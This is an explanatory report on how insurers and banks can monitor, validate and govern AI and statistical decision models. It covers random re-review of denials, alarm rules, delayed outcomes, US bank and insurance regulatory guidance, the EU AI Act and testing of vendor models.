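The insurer needs a record of every case, including approvals, because without them it can't calculate a denial rate or compare groups. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that logs the inputs, output, time and model version for each result, and what the clinician did with it. The insurer should add the cut-off in force that day, the documents the doctor opened, the date the letter went out and the result of any appeal.

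Some measures are easy enough to check every day, including the share of requests denied for each service, the share of the software's flags that doctors overrule, the number of decisions without a letter and the age of the oldest open request. In Arizona, where Medicare's contractor Zyter had sent no decision letters, the number of decisions without one would have grown with every decision. A count that suddenly drops to zero should also set off an alarm, since Starling's sanctions filter went seven months without an alert before anyone looked into it.

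Each morning the insurer can also run a few hundred old requests through the live software. If a result changes and nobody has approved a new version, something is wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends using fixed cases like these to detect changes in an automated grader. But fixed cases can't show whether a system still works on today's patients, so clinicians also have to review new cases. The insurer might have independent clinicians re-examine 17 randomly chosen denials a week, or 884 a year.

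The next decision is who receives the alarm. One insurer told DeFrain and colleagues that it notifies the person responsible for the program, who assesses the damage and reports significant problems to an executive committee. That person may also be responsible for the program's savings, so the alarm should go at the same time to someone who isn't, such as the head of compliance.

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has to act on what it finds. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) argues that oversight of AI often ends with a report or a dashboard and includes no rule for when to restrict or stop a system. The paper's framework is largely conceptual, and Alsayed tried it on facial recognition, not insurance, but the criticism fits several cases here. For example, Bank of America kept using its filter even though it contradicted 11,000 of the bank's own investigations.

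The insurer can write its stopping rule in advance. For example, it could stop the software from flagging requests if five or more of the week's 17 sampled denials are wrong. If about 10% of denials are normally wrong, chance alone would trigger this rule about once a year. If a fault raised that share to 40%, there would be an 87% chance of triggering the rule in the first week.

An insurer can keep deciding requests when it restricts or stops the software. The software can still approve clear requests while nurses and doctors review the rest without seeing its scores. If there are too few staff for that, the insurer can approve low-risk requests automatically until it fixes the fault, much as Innovaccer planned to do in Ohio.

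Many insurers don't control all the software they would have to monitor. DeFrain and colleagues report that 55% use some components from other companies and 15% rely on them entirely. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers should track drift and stability while the organisations using a tool check its safety in practice, but notes that data held in separate places can make this harder. The insurer knows who appealed but needs the supplier to tell it when the model changed, so the contract should require the supplier to announce every update and share its logs.

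### Re-reviewing a random sample

In random re-review, independent clinicians judge a random sample of denials, appealed or not, so the sample includes wrong denials that appeals miss. In an American Medical Association survey cited by Carroll, only 20% of physicians said they always appeal. Their reasons for not appealing included a lack of resources and the urgency of the patient's care.

The sample size depends on the error rate the insurer wants to rule out. If a share p of all denials are wrong, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 4.9%. So if clinicians review 300 denials and find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its denials are wrong. A single error in the sample raises that limit to about 1.6%.

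Estimating a higher rate takes more cases:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points, the insurer needs a sample of 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or about 860 denials. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many. A sample of 860 works nearly as well for a million denials as for 20,000. If each review costs $300, in line with what former Cigna executives said about full reviews, the sample costs about $258,000.

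In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General examined 247 randomly chosen denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%).

Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrong denials. They had reversed every one in the sample that somebody appealed, but an insurer that monitored only its appeals would have missed roughly four in five of its wrong denials.

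The same figures imply that about 11% of the denials still standing after three months were wrong. This is the closest available estimate of the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, which is missing from the nursing home disputes. But it covers all kinds of care and dates from a month before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans.

### Sampling within services and groups

The inspector general's sample was too small to give separate rates for each service. A simple random sample of an insurer's denials has the same weakness. If nursing facilities account for 3% of denials, a sample of 860 denials will include about 26 for nursing facilities. Even if all 26 were correct, the true error rate for nursing facility denials could be as high as 11%.

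The remedy is to draw a separate sample for each important service. In this invented example, an insurer reviews 300 denials of each type:

| Service | Share of all denials | Wrong in a sample of 300 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 70% | 15 | 5% |
| Injections | 27% | 24 | 8% |
| Nursing facilities | 3% | 120 | 40% |

Across all 900 sampled cases, 17.7% of the denials were wrong, but this overstates the insurer's overall error rate because the sample contains far too many nursing facility cases. Weighting each service's error rate by its share of all denials gives an overall rate of 6.9%. That figure would look tolerable on its own, even though the insurer is wrong in two of every five nursing facility denials.

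Uneven sampling made the overall estimate less precise. The inspector general's office took relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid burdening them with file requests. Each sampled case from the two largest insurers therefore stood for about 104 denials, compared with 21 for the nine smallest. A simple random sample of the same size would have given a somewhat narrower interval, roughly 9% to 18%.

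The insurer also needs separate samples for different groups of patients. It would have to review about 680 denials from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. It may not know which group each patient belongs to. Of the 84 insurers that answered the state survey's questions on testing, 32 used statistical methods to infer protected characteristics, such as estimating race from a person's surname and address.

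### Why expert reviewers disagree

Reviewers can disagree about a patient's condition, such as how likely she is to fall at home, or agree about it but apply different rules. In one of the inspector general's cases, an insurer refused an MRI scan for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient hadn't first completed six weeks of treatment. The reviewing physicians thought the scan was necessary given the patient's age, diagnosis and earlier X-ray, and Medicare's rule for MRI scans didn't require the six weeks.

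CMS told the inspector general's office that insurers could add their own evidence-based criteria if these didn't contradict Medicare's rules. The office couldn't tell whether CMS would have accepted some of the denials on that basis. So the 13.3% measures how often insurers refused care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered, and some of those denials may have been permissible at the time. An insurer should decide which standard applies before its reviewers start.

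Simple agreement rates make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Two reviewers who each marked a random 10% of denials as wrong would agree on 82% of them. If two reviewers each mark 10% as wrong and agree on 91% of denials, the second confirms only 55% of the errors the first found.

Even a small amount of reviewer error can spoil a test that requires a sample with no wrongful denials. If reviewers wrongly fault 1% of correct denials, they will find no faults in a sample of 300 only about one time in 20, even if the insurer has made no mistakes. The inspector general's office guarded against this by sending every denial that a physician thought medically unjustified to a panel of three, which had to reach a consensus. Denials that the first physician agreed with usually got no second medical opinion. The office's estimate of unjustified denials may therefore be too low, because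 the panel usually had no chance to catch those the first physician missed.

Reviewers' standards can also shift over time. To detect this, the insurer can slip a few previously reviewed cases into each month's sample. If reviewers start to fault denials they used to accept, a rise in the error rate may come from the reviewers rather than the software.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Clinicians can judge a denial from the file the day after the doctor signs it, but a lender has to wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, notes that true outcomes are often unavailable while a model is running. Teams therefore watch for changes in the model's inputs and predictions. But measures of these changes, such as the population stability index, can stay flat while defaults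 double.

Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier warning, if the lender compares loans of the same age. Suppose 1% of a lender's one-year loans normally default by month 3 and 6% by month 12. The lender has 10,000 loans that have reached month 12, and 600 of them have defaulted. It then makes 10,000 new loans, and 200 of them default by month 3. The default rate across all 20,000 loans is now 4%, down from 6%, even though the new loans are defaulting at twice the usual rate.

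Waiting won't show a lender whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the model would refuse. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year might lend to 200 of them. If 20% default and each default costs $5,000, the lender loses $200,000, less whatever interest the other 160 pay. In return, it learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about 5.5 percentage points. The 40 people who default also damage their credit records, and might have been better off without the loan. The lender can reduce both its losses and the harm to borrowers by choosing mainly from applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off. They are the least risky of those refused, and their results are the most useful for deciding whether to move the cut-off. Random approvals are much harder to justify for mortgages, because US law requires the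 lender to judge that the borrower can repay.

The lender can instead buy credit bureau data a year later to see how the people it refused have handled loans from other lenders. This requires no risky loans, but the data cover only people another lender approved, who are probably better risks than the rest. Suppose 400 of 1,000 refused applicants got a loan elsewhere and 10% of them defaulted. If 25% of the other 600 would have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group is 19%. The other loans may also have been smaller or cheaper than the one the lender refused.

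Insurers also can't observe how a patient would have recovered with the care she was denied. They can count how many patients return to hospital soon after a denial, but some would have gone back anyway. Re-reviewing denials gives them a clinical judgment much sooner, though it doesn't show how much harm a denial did.

### When to raise the alarm

Every rate varies from week to week, so the insurer has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. A control chart plots the rate over time and marks the range it should normally stay within.

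Suppose an insurer decides 100 appeals a week and normally overturns 80% of the denials, roughly the 2023 rate in Medicare Advantage. Chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Alarm limits are commonly set three standard deviations from the average, which here means 68% and 92%. If the insurer overturns 93 denials one week, the alarm goes off.

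Those limits produce few false alarms but are slow to detect a modest change, and tightening them speeds up detection at the risk of more false alarms. A third method, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations that a weekly limit ignores. Each week the insurer subtracts 82 from the number of denials it overturned and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it would fall below. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 16.

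| Alarm rule | False alarms if nothing has changed | Average delay if the rate rises to 84% | Average delay if it rises to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rate outside 68–92% | One every 10 years | 3 years | 13 weeks |
| Weekly rate outside 72–88% | One every 7 months | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Running total reaches 16 | One every 8 years | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |

If the insurer overturned 85, 88, 83, 86 and 87 denials in five successive weeks, the running total would be 3, 9, 10, 14 and 19, and would trigger an alarm in the fifth week even though every weekly rate stayed within both sets of limits.

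False alarms matter more when a firm watches many figures at once. With separate charts for 50 services, the tighter weekly limits would give between one and two false alarms a week, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The running totals would give about one every two months.

An ordinary significance test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run every week, has a 93% chance of giving at least one over 52 independent weeks. Sequential tests limit the total risk of a false alarm across repeated checks. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for statistically valid tests that need few expert-checked cases, and criticise existing monitoring in health care as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

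The overturn rate also has weaknesses that no alarm rule can fix. If the software starts to deny twice as many requests, valid and invalid alike, the rate may not change. Insurers were already overturning 95% of appealed nursing facility denials in June 2024, which leaves little room for a rise. The number of overturned denials per 1,000 requests would be more informative in both cases. A falling overturn rate doesn't always mean improvement, because the staff who decide appeals may have become stricter.

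### How many firms monitor, and what they catch

Most large US health insurers report some monitoring. Of the 84 that answered DeFrain and colleagues' questions on testing, 64 (76%) tested their models for drift, 59 (70%) audited them, and 53 (63%) kept documentation on unfair discrimination.

The insurers' descriptions of this work vary greatly. One uses automatic, real-time monitoring for the models it launched in 2024, but tests its older models by hand and only periodically. Another uses control charts. Some wrote only that they follow an industry-standard approach. One insurer that reported auditing its models explained that it had no AI-specific audits, but that its general audit policies covered the models.

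One insurer audits daily how often employees correct the output of models that classify documents and extract information from them. If the corrections show that a model's accuracy has fallen below a set level, the insurer retrains it. This is quick and cheap, but it assumes that employees notice the mistakes. If they become less careful, they will make fewer corrections and the model will appear to improve.

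When describing their drift checks, none of the insurers mentioned a fault that the checks had found. The survey is therefore good evidence that insurers have monitoring, but very weak evidence that it works.

Monitoring appears to be much rarer for medical AI. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Some hospitals may monitor tools that lack a plan, and some plans may never have been carried out. Naveed and colleagues found that research on monitoring focuses far more on accuracy and drift than on responsible use, which includes fairness. They also cite an earlier review of health care AI that found little evidence on how to monitor performance in practice.

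The inspector general's study provides the best evidence that checking finds faults. Some insurers discovered their own mistakes while preparing files that investigators had picked at random. One had refused to pay a $108 physical therapy claim because its system had wrongly treated the provider as out of network. While looking into that claim, the insurer found that the same programming error might have affected 163 other payment requests. The error was in ordinary claims software, not AI, but reviewing a random sample can reveal a faulty model in the same way.

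The study also looked at claims that insurers refused to pay after treatment. An estimated 18% of the denied claims met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules, and were denied mostly because of human or system errors. The investigators discarded 67 of the 250 payment cases they drew, some because they were duplicates or weren't real requests for payment. An insurer that starts its own sampling should draw extra cases to allow for discards.

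According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS auditors reviewed samples of insurers' denials every year but did not calculate what share was inappropriate, so the audits don't show whether an insurer is improving.

### The first sign of each failure

No single measure would have caught all the failures described so far. Bajaj cites a study of seven ways AI agents failed in live use. In that study, no standard metric detected more than two of the seven. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

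Most of the failures below were silent, but monitoring the right signal could have revealed many of them within days. The detection times are estimates that assume the firm was already collecting the data.

| Failure | Signal that would show it first | Likely time to warning |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts cost instead of illness (care management algorithm) | Patients with the same score are sicker in one group | Before launch, using past records |
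| Input disadvantages a group (alleged at Earnest) | A low adverse impact ratio | Weeks |
| Forecast becomes a limit (alleged for nH Predict) | Payment ends on the predicted day unusually often | Weeks |
| Doctors sign without reading (Cigna's PxDx) | Denials signed with the patient's file unopened | One day |
| Unfinished launch (WISeR) | Decisions without letters, and the age of the oldest request | Days |
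| Filter flags honest customers (Bank of America) | Investigators clear most of a random sample of flagged reports | Weeks |
| Filter misses listed people (Starling) | A listed name entered as a test raises no alert | Minutes |
| Wrong input data (Equifax) | Independent recalculation of a few dozen files gives different values | Days |
| Borrowers become riskier at the same score | Missed early payments, comparing loans of the same age | One to three months |
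| Unauthorised change to a model (Two Sigma) | The live settings don't match the approved version | One day |
| Staff raise a model's offers (alleged at Zillow) | The gap between the model's price and the final offer widens | Days |
| Assistant gives wrong answers | Experts find errors in a random sample of conversations | About a week |
| Automated grader misses errors | The grader passes wrong answers planted as a test | One day |
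| Voice bot ends calls without helping | The same customers call back | Days |

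## Assurance before and after launch

In assurance, someone who didn't build the system and has no stake in it examines the evidence, including measurements from monitoring, and decides whether the firm may launch the system, may keep using it or must stop.

The same figure can lead to different decisions depending on who reads it. If an insurer's doctors rarely overrule its software, a manager responsible for the software's savings may conclude that it is nearly always right. An independent reviewer might withhold approval until the doctors had passed a test of whether they catch planted errors.

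### How US banks learned to check models

Banking has one of the most developed systems for making such decisions. Its best-known statement is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The agencies recognised two sources of risk: a model that gives wrong results, and a sound model that a bank uses for the wrong purpose. Patients allege the second problem with nH Predict.

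The first requirement was an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, actual use, restrictions, inputs, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned checks. The inventory matters because firms can lose track of the models they run, as State Farm's apparent uncertainty in court about its own screening tools suggests.

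Validation came next and had three parts. Validators examined whether the design made sense, including whether the developers had justified any proxy. They confirmed that the live system used the right data and code, and looked into cases where staff had overridden the model. They also compared the model's predictions with real outcomes from a period the developers hadn't used to build it. After changing the model, the bank was to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes.

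The agencies wanted validators who were not responsible for building or using the model and had no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers could run some of the tests if an independent person reviewed the work critically. The agencies called this principle "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the right incentives, and one whose critical reports get no response lacks influence.

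The agencies also warned that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, an insurer's cost manager has little reason to ask whether a model's forecasts of nursing stays are too short.

If validation found serious deficiencies, the bank was not supposed to use the model except under tight constraints. It was also expected to review each model at least once a year and to give control staff the authority to restrict models. Internal auditors would then examine whether the whole process worked, without repeating it.

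The system has a weakness in protecting customers. The agencies listed financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as consequences of model risk, but not harm to customers. A bank loses more when a credit model approves a bad borrower than when it wrongly refuses a reliable one, because it loses the loan rather than some interest. A bank could therefore follow SR 11-7 faithfully while concentrating on avoiding bad loans, and fair lending law only partly protects the reliable borrowers it refuses.

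### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but loosens much of the rest:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
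|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | All those the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and changes warrant |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, with the reasons documented and other controls in place | Also for an urgent business need, with attention to limits and controls |
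| Power to stop | Control staff should have authority to restrict a model | Challengers should have the standing and influence to bring about change |
| Supplier disappears | Bank should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

The agencies also said that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the change also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

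Some of this is defensible. A small bank with one simple scorecard doesn't need a validation department, and an annual review of an unchanged model may find little. But a bank's size is a poor guide to how many people its models can hurt. A lender with $20 billion in assets can refuse tens of thousands of applicants a year. The new definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it might not cover a filter like Bank of America's.

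The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Machine learning models that score borrowers or flag fraud remain covered. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to the excluded tools. Stanley (2026) makes the same point in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* and says regulators consider definitive guidance impractical because the technology changes so fast.

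By June, federal examiners were asking about AI in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the agency's new name for AI, adopted after an October executive order, and doesn't mean that banks are using systems smarter than people.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. These criteria are a better test than whether the software counts as a model, and they would have covered several of the fixed rules that harmed customers. The agency expects to update the framework regularly, which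 weakens the argument that fast-moving technology made guidance impractical. However, the framework mostly lists what banks "could" or "may" do.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI in September. Examiners also need a way to make banks answer their questions. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally.

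### The insurance regulators' bulletin and questionnaire

States are the main regulators of US insurers. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can issue to its insurers, and about half the states had done so by 2025. States that issue it remind insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing, testing and monitoring its AI systems, including those it buys. The bulletin creates no new offence, so a regulator still has to show that an insurer broke some other law.

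Regulators developed a questionnaire, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, to find out what insurers do in practice. In the first part, insurers count their AI systems by task, with a separate row for prior authorization and similar reviews. The second part covers governance, including whether someone independent of the developers tests each system and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced one. The other two parts cover high-risk models and their data.

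The insurer decides which of its models are high-risk. An insurer that uses a model to forecast nursing stays might rate it as low-risk because a doctor signs every denial. The regulator can ask for the full inventory, but it can question that rating only if it notices the entry. Regulators can also choose which questions to ask, and the answers stay confidential, so patients and researchers won't learn from them directly.

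Twelve states began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026, some during planned examinations and others as a separate inquiry. The regulators aimed to adopt a final version at their autumn meeting, according to NAIC minutes (2026). In September they widened the pilot (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*). The NAIC can't require any state to use the questionnaire. California began its own inquiry in November, asking insurers how they use AI and planning a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

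How much regulators learn from the questionnaire will depend on what answers they accept. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told them in August that an insurer should be able to produce a real case in which a person challenged a system's result, changed it or stopped the process. In his view, a dashboard that never leads to change is weak evidence. He said the most consistent answer he hears is that there is a human in the loop, and that he hadn't seen much documentation. His impressions come from conversations, not a survey, but they fit the Cigna case, which showed that a doctor's signature can be poor evidence of meaningful review.

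### Europe and the UK

Unlike the guidance from US agencies, the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and for life and health insurance pricing. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The lender or insurer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using the system, the lender or insurer must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and plan what to do if harm occurs.

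Because of the EU's postponement, these duties may not apply until December 2027. Even then, they will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting the new requirements.

The Act also requires less independence than SR 11-7 did. Providers of credit scoring and insurance pricing systems can assess their own compliance without an outside check. The insurance category covers pricing and risk assessment, not decisions about whether to pay for treatment, so a private insurer that used a forecast to end nursing care would probably fall outside it unless the insurer was acting for a public authority.

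The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied principles much like SR 11-7, including a model inventory and independent validation. The principles also call for a named senior manager to take responsibility. They apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

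The FCA said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI. It relies partly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they achieve them. On paper, the duty addresses the gap in SR 11-7, because a firm has to look for harm to customers as well as to itself. The duty doesn't specify how a firm should test a model, so its effect depends largely on whether the FCA asks to see the results.

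### What belongs in an assurance file

An assurance file brings together the evidence for one system and one use. This is how an insurer might fill it in for a model that forecasts nursing stays:

| Part of the file | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps staff plan a patient's return home; must not determine when payment ends |
| Target | Days of care that clinicians judged necessary, not days the insurer paid for |
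| Test data | 5,000 recent stays that the developers never saw, including some that patients won on appeal |
| Results by group | Average error by age, race, diagnosis and whether the patient lives alone |
| Staged launch | Size of each stage, and the results needed to move to the next |
| Limits | Not for patients with dementia, because the test data include too few |
| Fallback | Staff schedule reviews without the forecast |
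| Supplier's duties | Notice before every update, access to logs, and the right to test |

The file should end with a decision, the name of the person who made it and the date it expires. It should also record objections, so that if a validator thinks the target is wrong and an executive approves the model anyway, a later investigator can see who knew about the problem.

The entry for intended use matters most when the use changes. If managers later start rewarding staff for keeping patients' stays close to the forecast, the model is unchanged and still passes every technical test. But the use no longer matches the file, so the approval lapses and someone has to decide whether to approve the new use.

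A staged launch usually begins in shadow mode, in which the software scores real requests but nobody sees the scores. Shadow mode can reveal faulty data and odd results without affecting patients. It can't show whether doctors will defer to the software or whether the letters will go out, because nobody is acting on its output. The insurer needs a small live stage to find that out, and CMS skipped this stage when it started WISeR in six states at once.

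Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 requests a month, and new software causes wrong denials in 2% of the requests it handles. If the fault takes a month to find, a full launch harms 400 patients, while a launch limited to 5% of requests harms 20.

A rollout stage can also be too small to reveal a fault. In a stage of 1,000 requests, nursing facilities might account for 30. If the software gets an average of one in 20 nursing facility requests wrong, there is a 21% chance that those 30 will include no errors. The insurer would need about 60 such requests to reduce that chance to 5%, so it should extend the stage for that service instead of relying on the total. It should also avoid starting with the easiest cases, since success with those is weak evidence that the software will handle the rest correctly.

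### When the supplier won't share the details

Firms buy many of these models, and suppliers often treat the code and training data as trade secrets. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require evidence from suppliers about a model's design, test results and limitations. In 2026, the agencies said that a bank might not receive the code, data or method, but that the same principles still apply. Imsirovic told insurance regulators that the rights to test a model and to be told about important updates can be much harder to get than other controls.

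A buyer can still learn a lot about a model without seeing how it works inside. For example, the buyer can resubmit 1,000 past loan applications with only the applicant's college changed. If 80 decisions change, the model is using the college. The buyer should also change several inputs together, because some effects appear only in combination. This method doesn't work if the supplier adds its own data, such as information linked to the applicant's address, that the buyer can't see or hold constant.

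The buyer can also compare the scores with outcomes in its own records. An insurer that has patients' medical records could check whether a "risk" score tracks illness or only spending, even if the supplier won't say what the model was trained to predict. It should use cases more recent than the model, since older ones may have been in the training data and would make the model look better than it is. The buyer can also build a simple model from the same records. If the supplier's model predicts no better, the buyer has little reason to accept the secrecy.

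If a supplier won't allow even these tests, the buyer can restrict what the model does. An insurer might use it only to speed up approvals, so that most of its errors cost the insurer money rather than deprive patients of care.

A small insurer may have too little bargaining power to demand more. Regulators could help by examining a widely used model once for all its buyers. naviHealth alone processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's 2026 study. A fault in its process could therefore affect a large share of patients at once, while each insurer would see only the effect on its own members.

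A company's power over a supplier also depends on whether it can manage without that supplier. An insurer that has dismissed the nurses who used to schedule reviews can't easily switch off the software that replaced them, even if its contract allows it. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask about staff cuts. A fallback needs people who still know how to do the work, and the insurer should practise using it before an emergency.

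### Does assurance work?

Several firms had some form of assurance and failed anyway. If Massachusetts is right that Earnest's compliance officer never received the required certificates, nothing in the company's policy blocked a lending criterion that lacked one. Two Sigma approved its models but left their settings open to later changes. Bank of America introduced its filter nine years after its regulator, the OCC, helped write SR 11-7. The bank's own investigations gave it outcome data, but it let the filter's results override their findings.

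UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board reviewed nH Predict. The reviews aren't public, and no court has found that the company misused the tool, so the case doesn't show that the board failed. But outsiders can't judge the board just from knowing that it existed. They would need to know who sat on it, whether it saw how coordinators used the forecasts, and whether it had ever stopped anything.

Upstart's case is an unusually clear example of an independent examiner without the power to enforce its conclusions. Relman Colfax was independent and competent, and had access to the model, but it couldn't make Upstart accept its test for choosing a less discriminatory model. The final decision belonged to Upstart, the company being examined, regardless of who had the better argument.

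In these cases, reviewers lacked the power to stop the system, or failed to use it, at least as often as they lacked independence. Outcome data were missing more often when the harm fell on customers, as with refused loans and unappealed insurance denials. Even an independent validator with full authority would approve a harmful model if the only outcome data available were the firm's own losses.

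None of this shows that assurance is useless, because its successes leave little public trace. When a validator rejects a bad model before launch, no customer complaints or court cases follow. A fair test would compare how many wrong decisions independent reviewers find at similar firms with strong and weak assurance, but the cases here don't allow that comparison.

A firm can test its own validation process. The 2011 guidance suggested looking for instances in which validation had changed a model or its use. If a team has reviewed 200 models and never restricted one, either the models are exceptionally good or the team has no influence. The firm could find out by submitting a model with a deliberate fault, such as a target that favours one group, and checking whether it is approved.

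### Cost, delay and overlapping rules

Industry groups heavily criticised the insurance questionnaire before the pilot began, according to *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025). The usual objections to assurance requirements are that they cost too much, delay useful systems and duplicate other rules.

Cost is a serious problem for small firms. If independent validation costs $300,000 a year for each model, a lender with 20 models would pay $6 million a year. It makes sense to spend according to the possible harm, with a full review for a model that can end someone's care and almost none for one that sorts internal mail. For the riskiest models, the cost may be easy to justify on financial grounds alone, since $300,000 a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million settlement, the size of Equifax's, by 0.3 percentage points.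 But most firms never face such a settlement, and they don't count harm that customers never trace to them, so firms left to themselves will tend to spend too little.

Delaying a launch can also hurt people, since the existing system may be worse than the new model. Bank of America's surge in fraud reports was the kind of urgent need the 2026 guidance allows for, but it justified only a temporary measure with limits. The bank could have held only the disputed payment and set the filter to switch off on a fixed date unless someone independent renewed it. Neither step would have delayed the launch for long.

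The complaint about overlap is partly fair, because one insurer may answer to dozens of states as well as federal agencies. The questionnaire partly allows for this by letting an insurer submit an inventory it already has, and a regulator may accept answers that the insurer gave another state if they are still current. A single law would be another remedy. In 2025 the NAIC asked whether insurers needed uniform legal requirements for AI, according to National Law Review's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025). A representative of property insurers replied that the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law and preferred further guidance, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). Each state could amend a model law and so add to the overlap, which makes the insurers' position understandable. But guidance that states can adopt, alter or ignore also leaves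 insurers with rules that differ by state, and it gives regulators less power to act on what they find.
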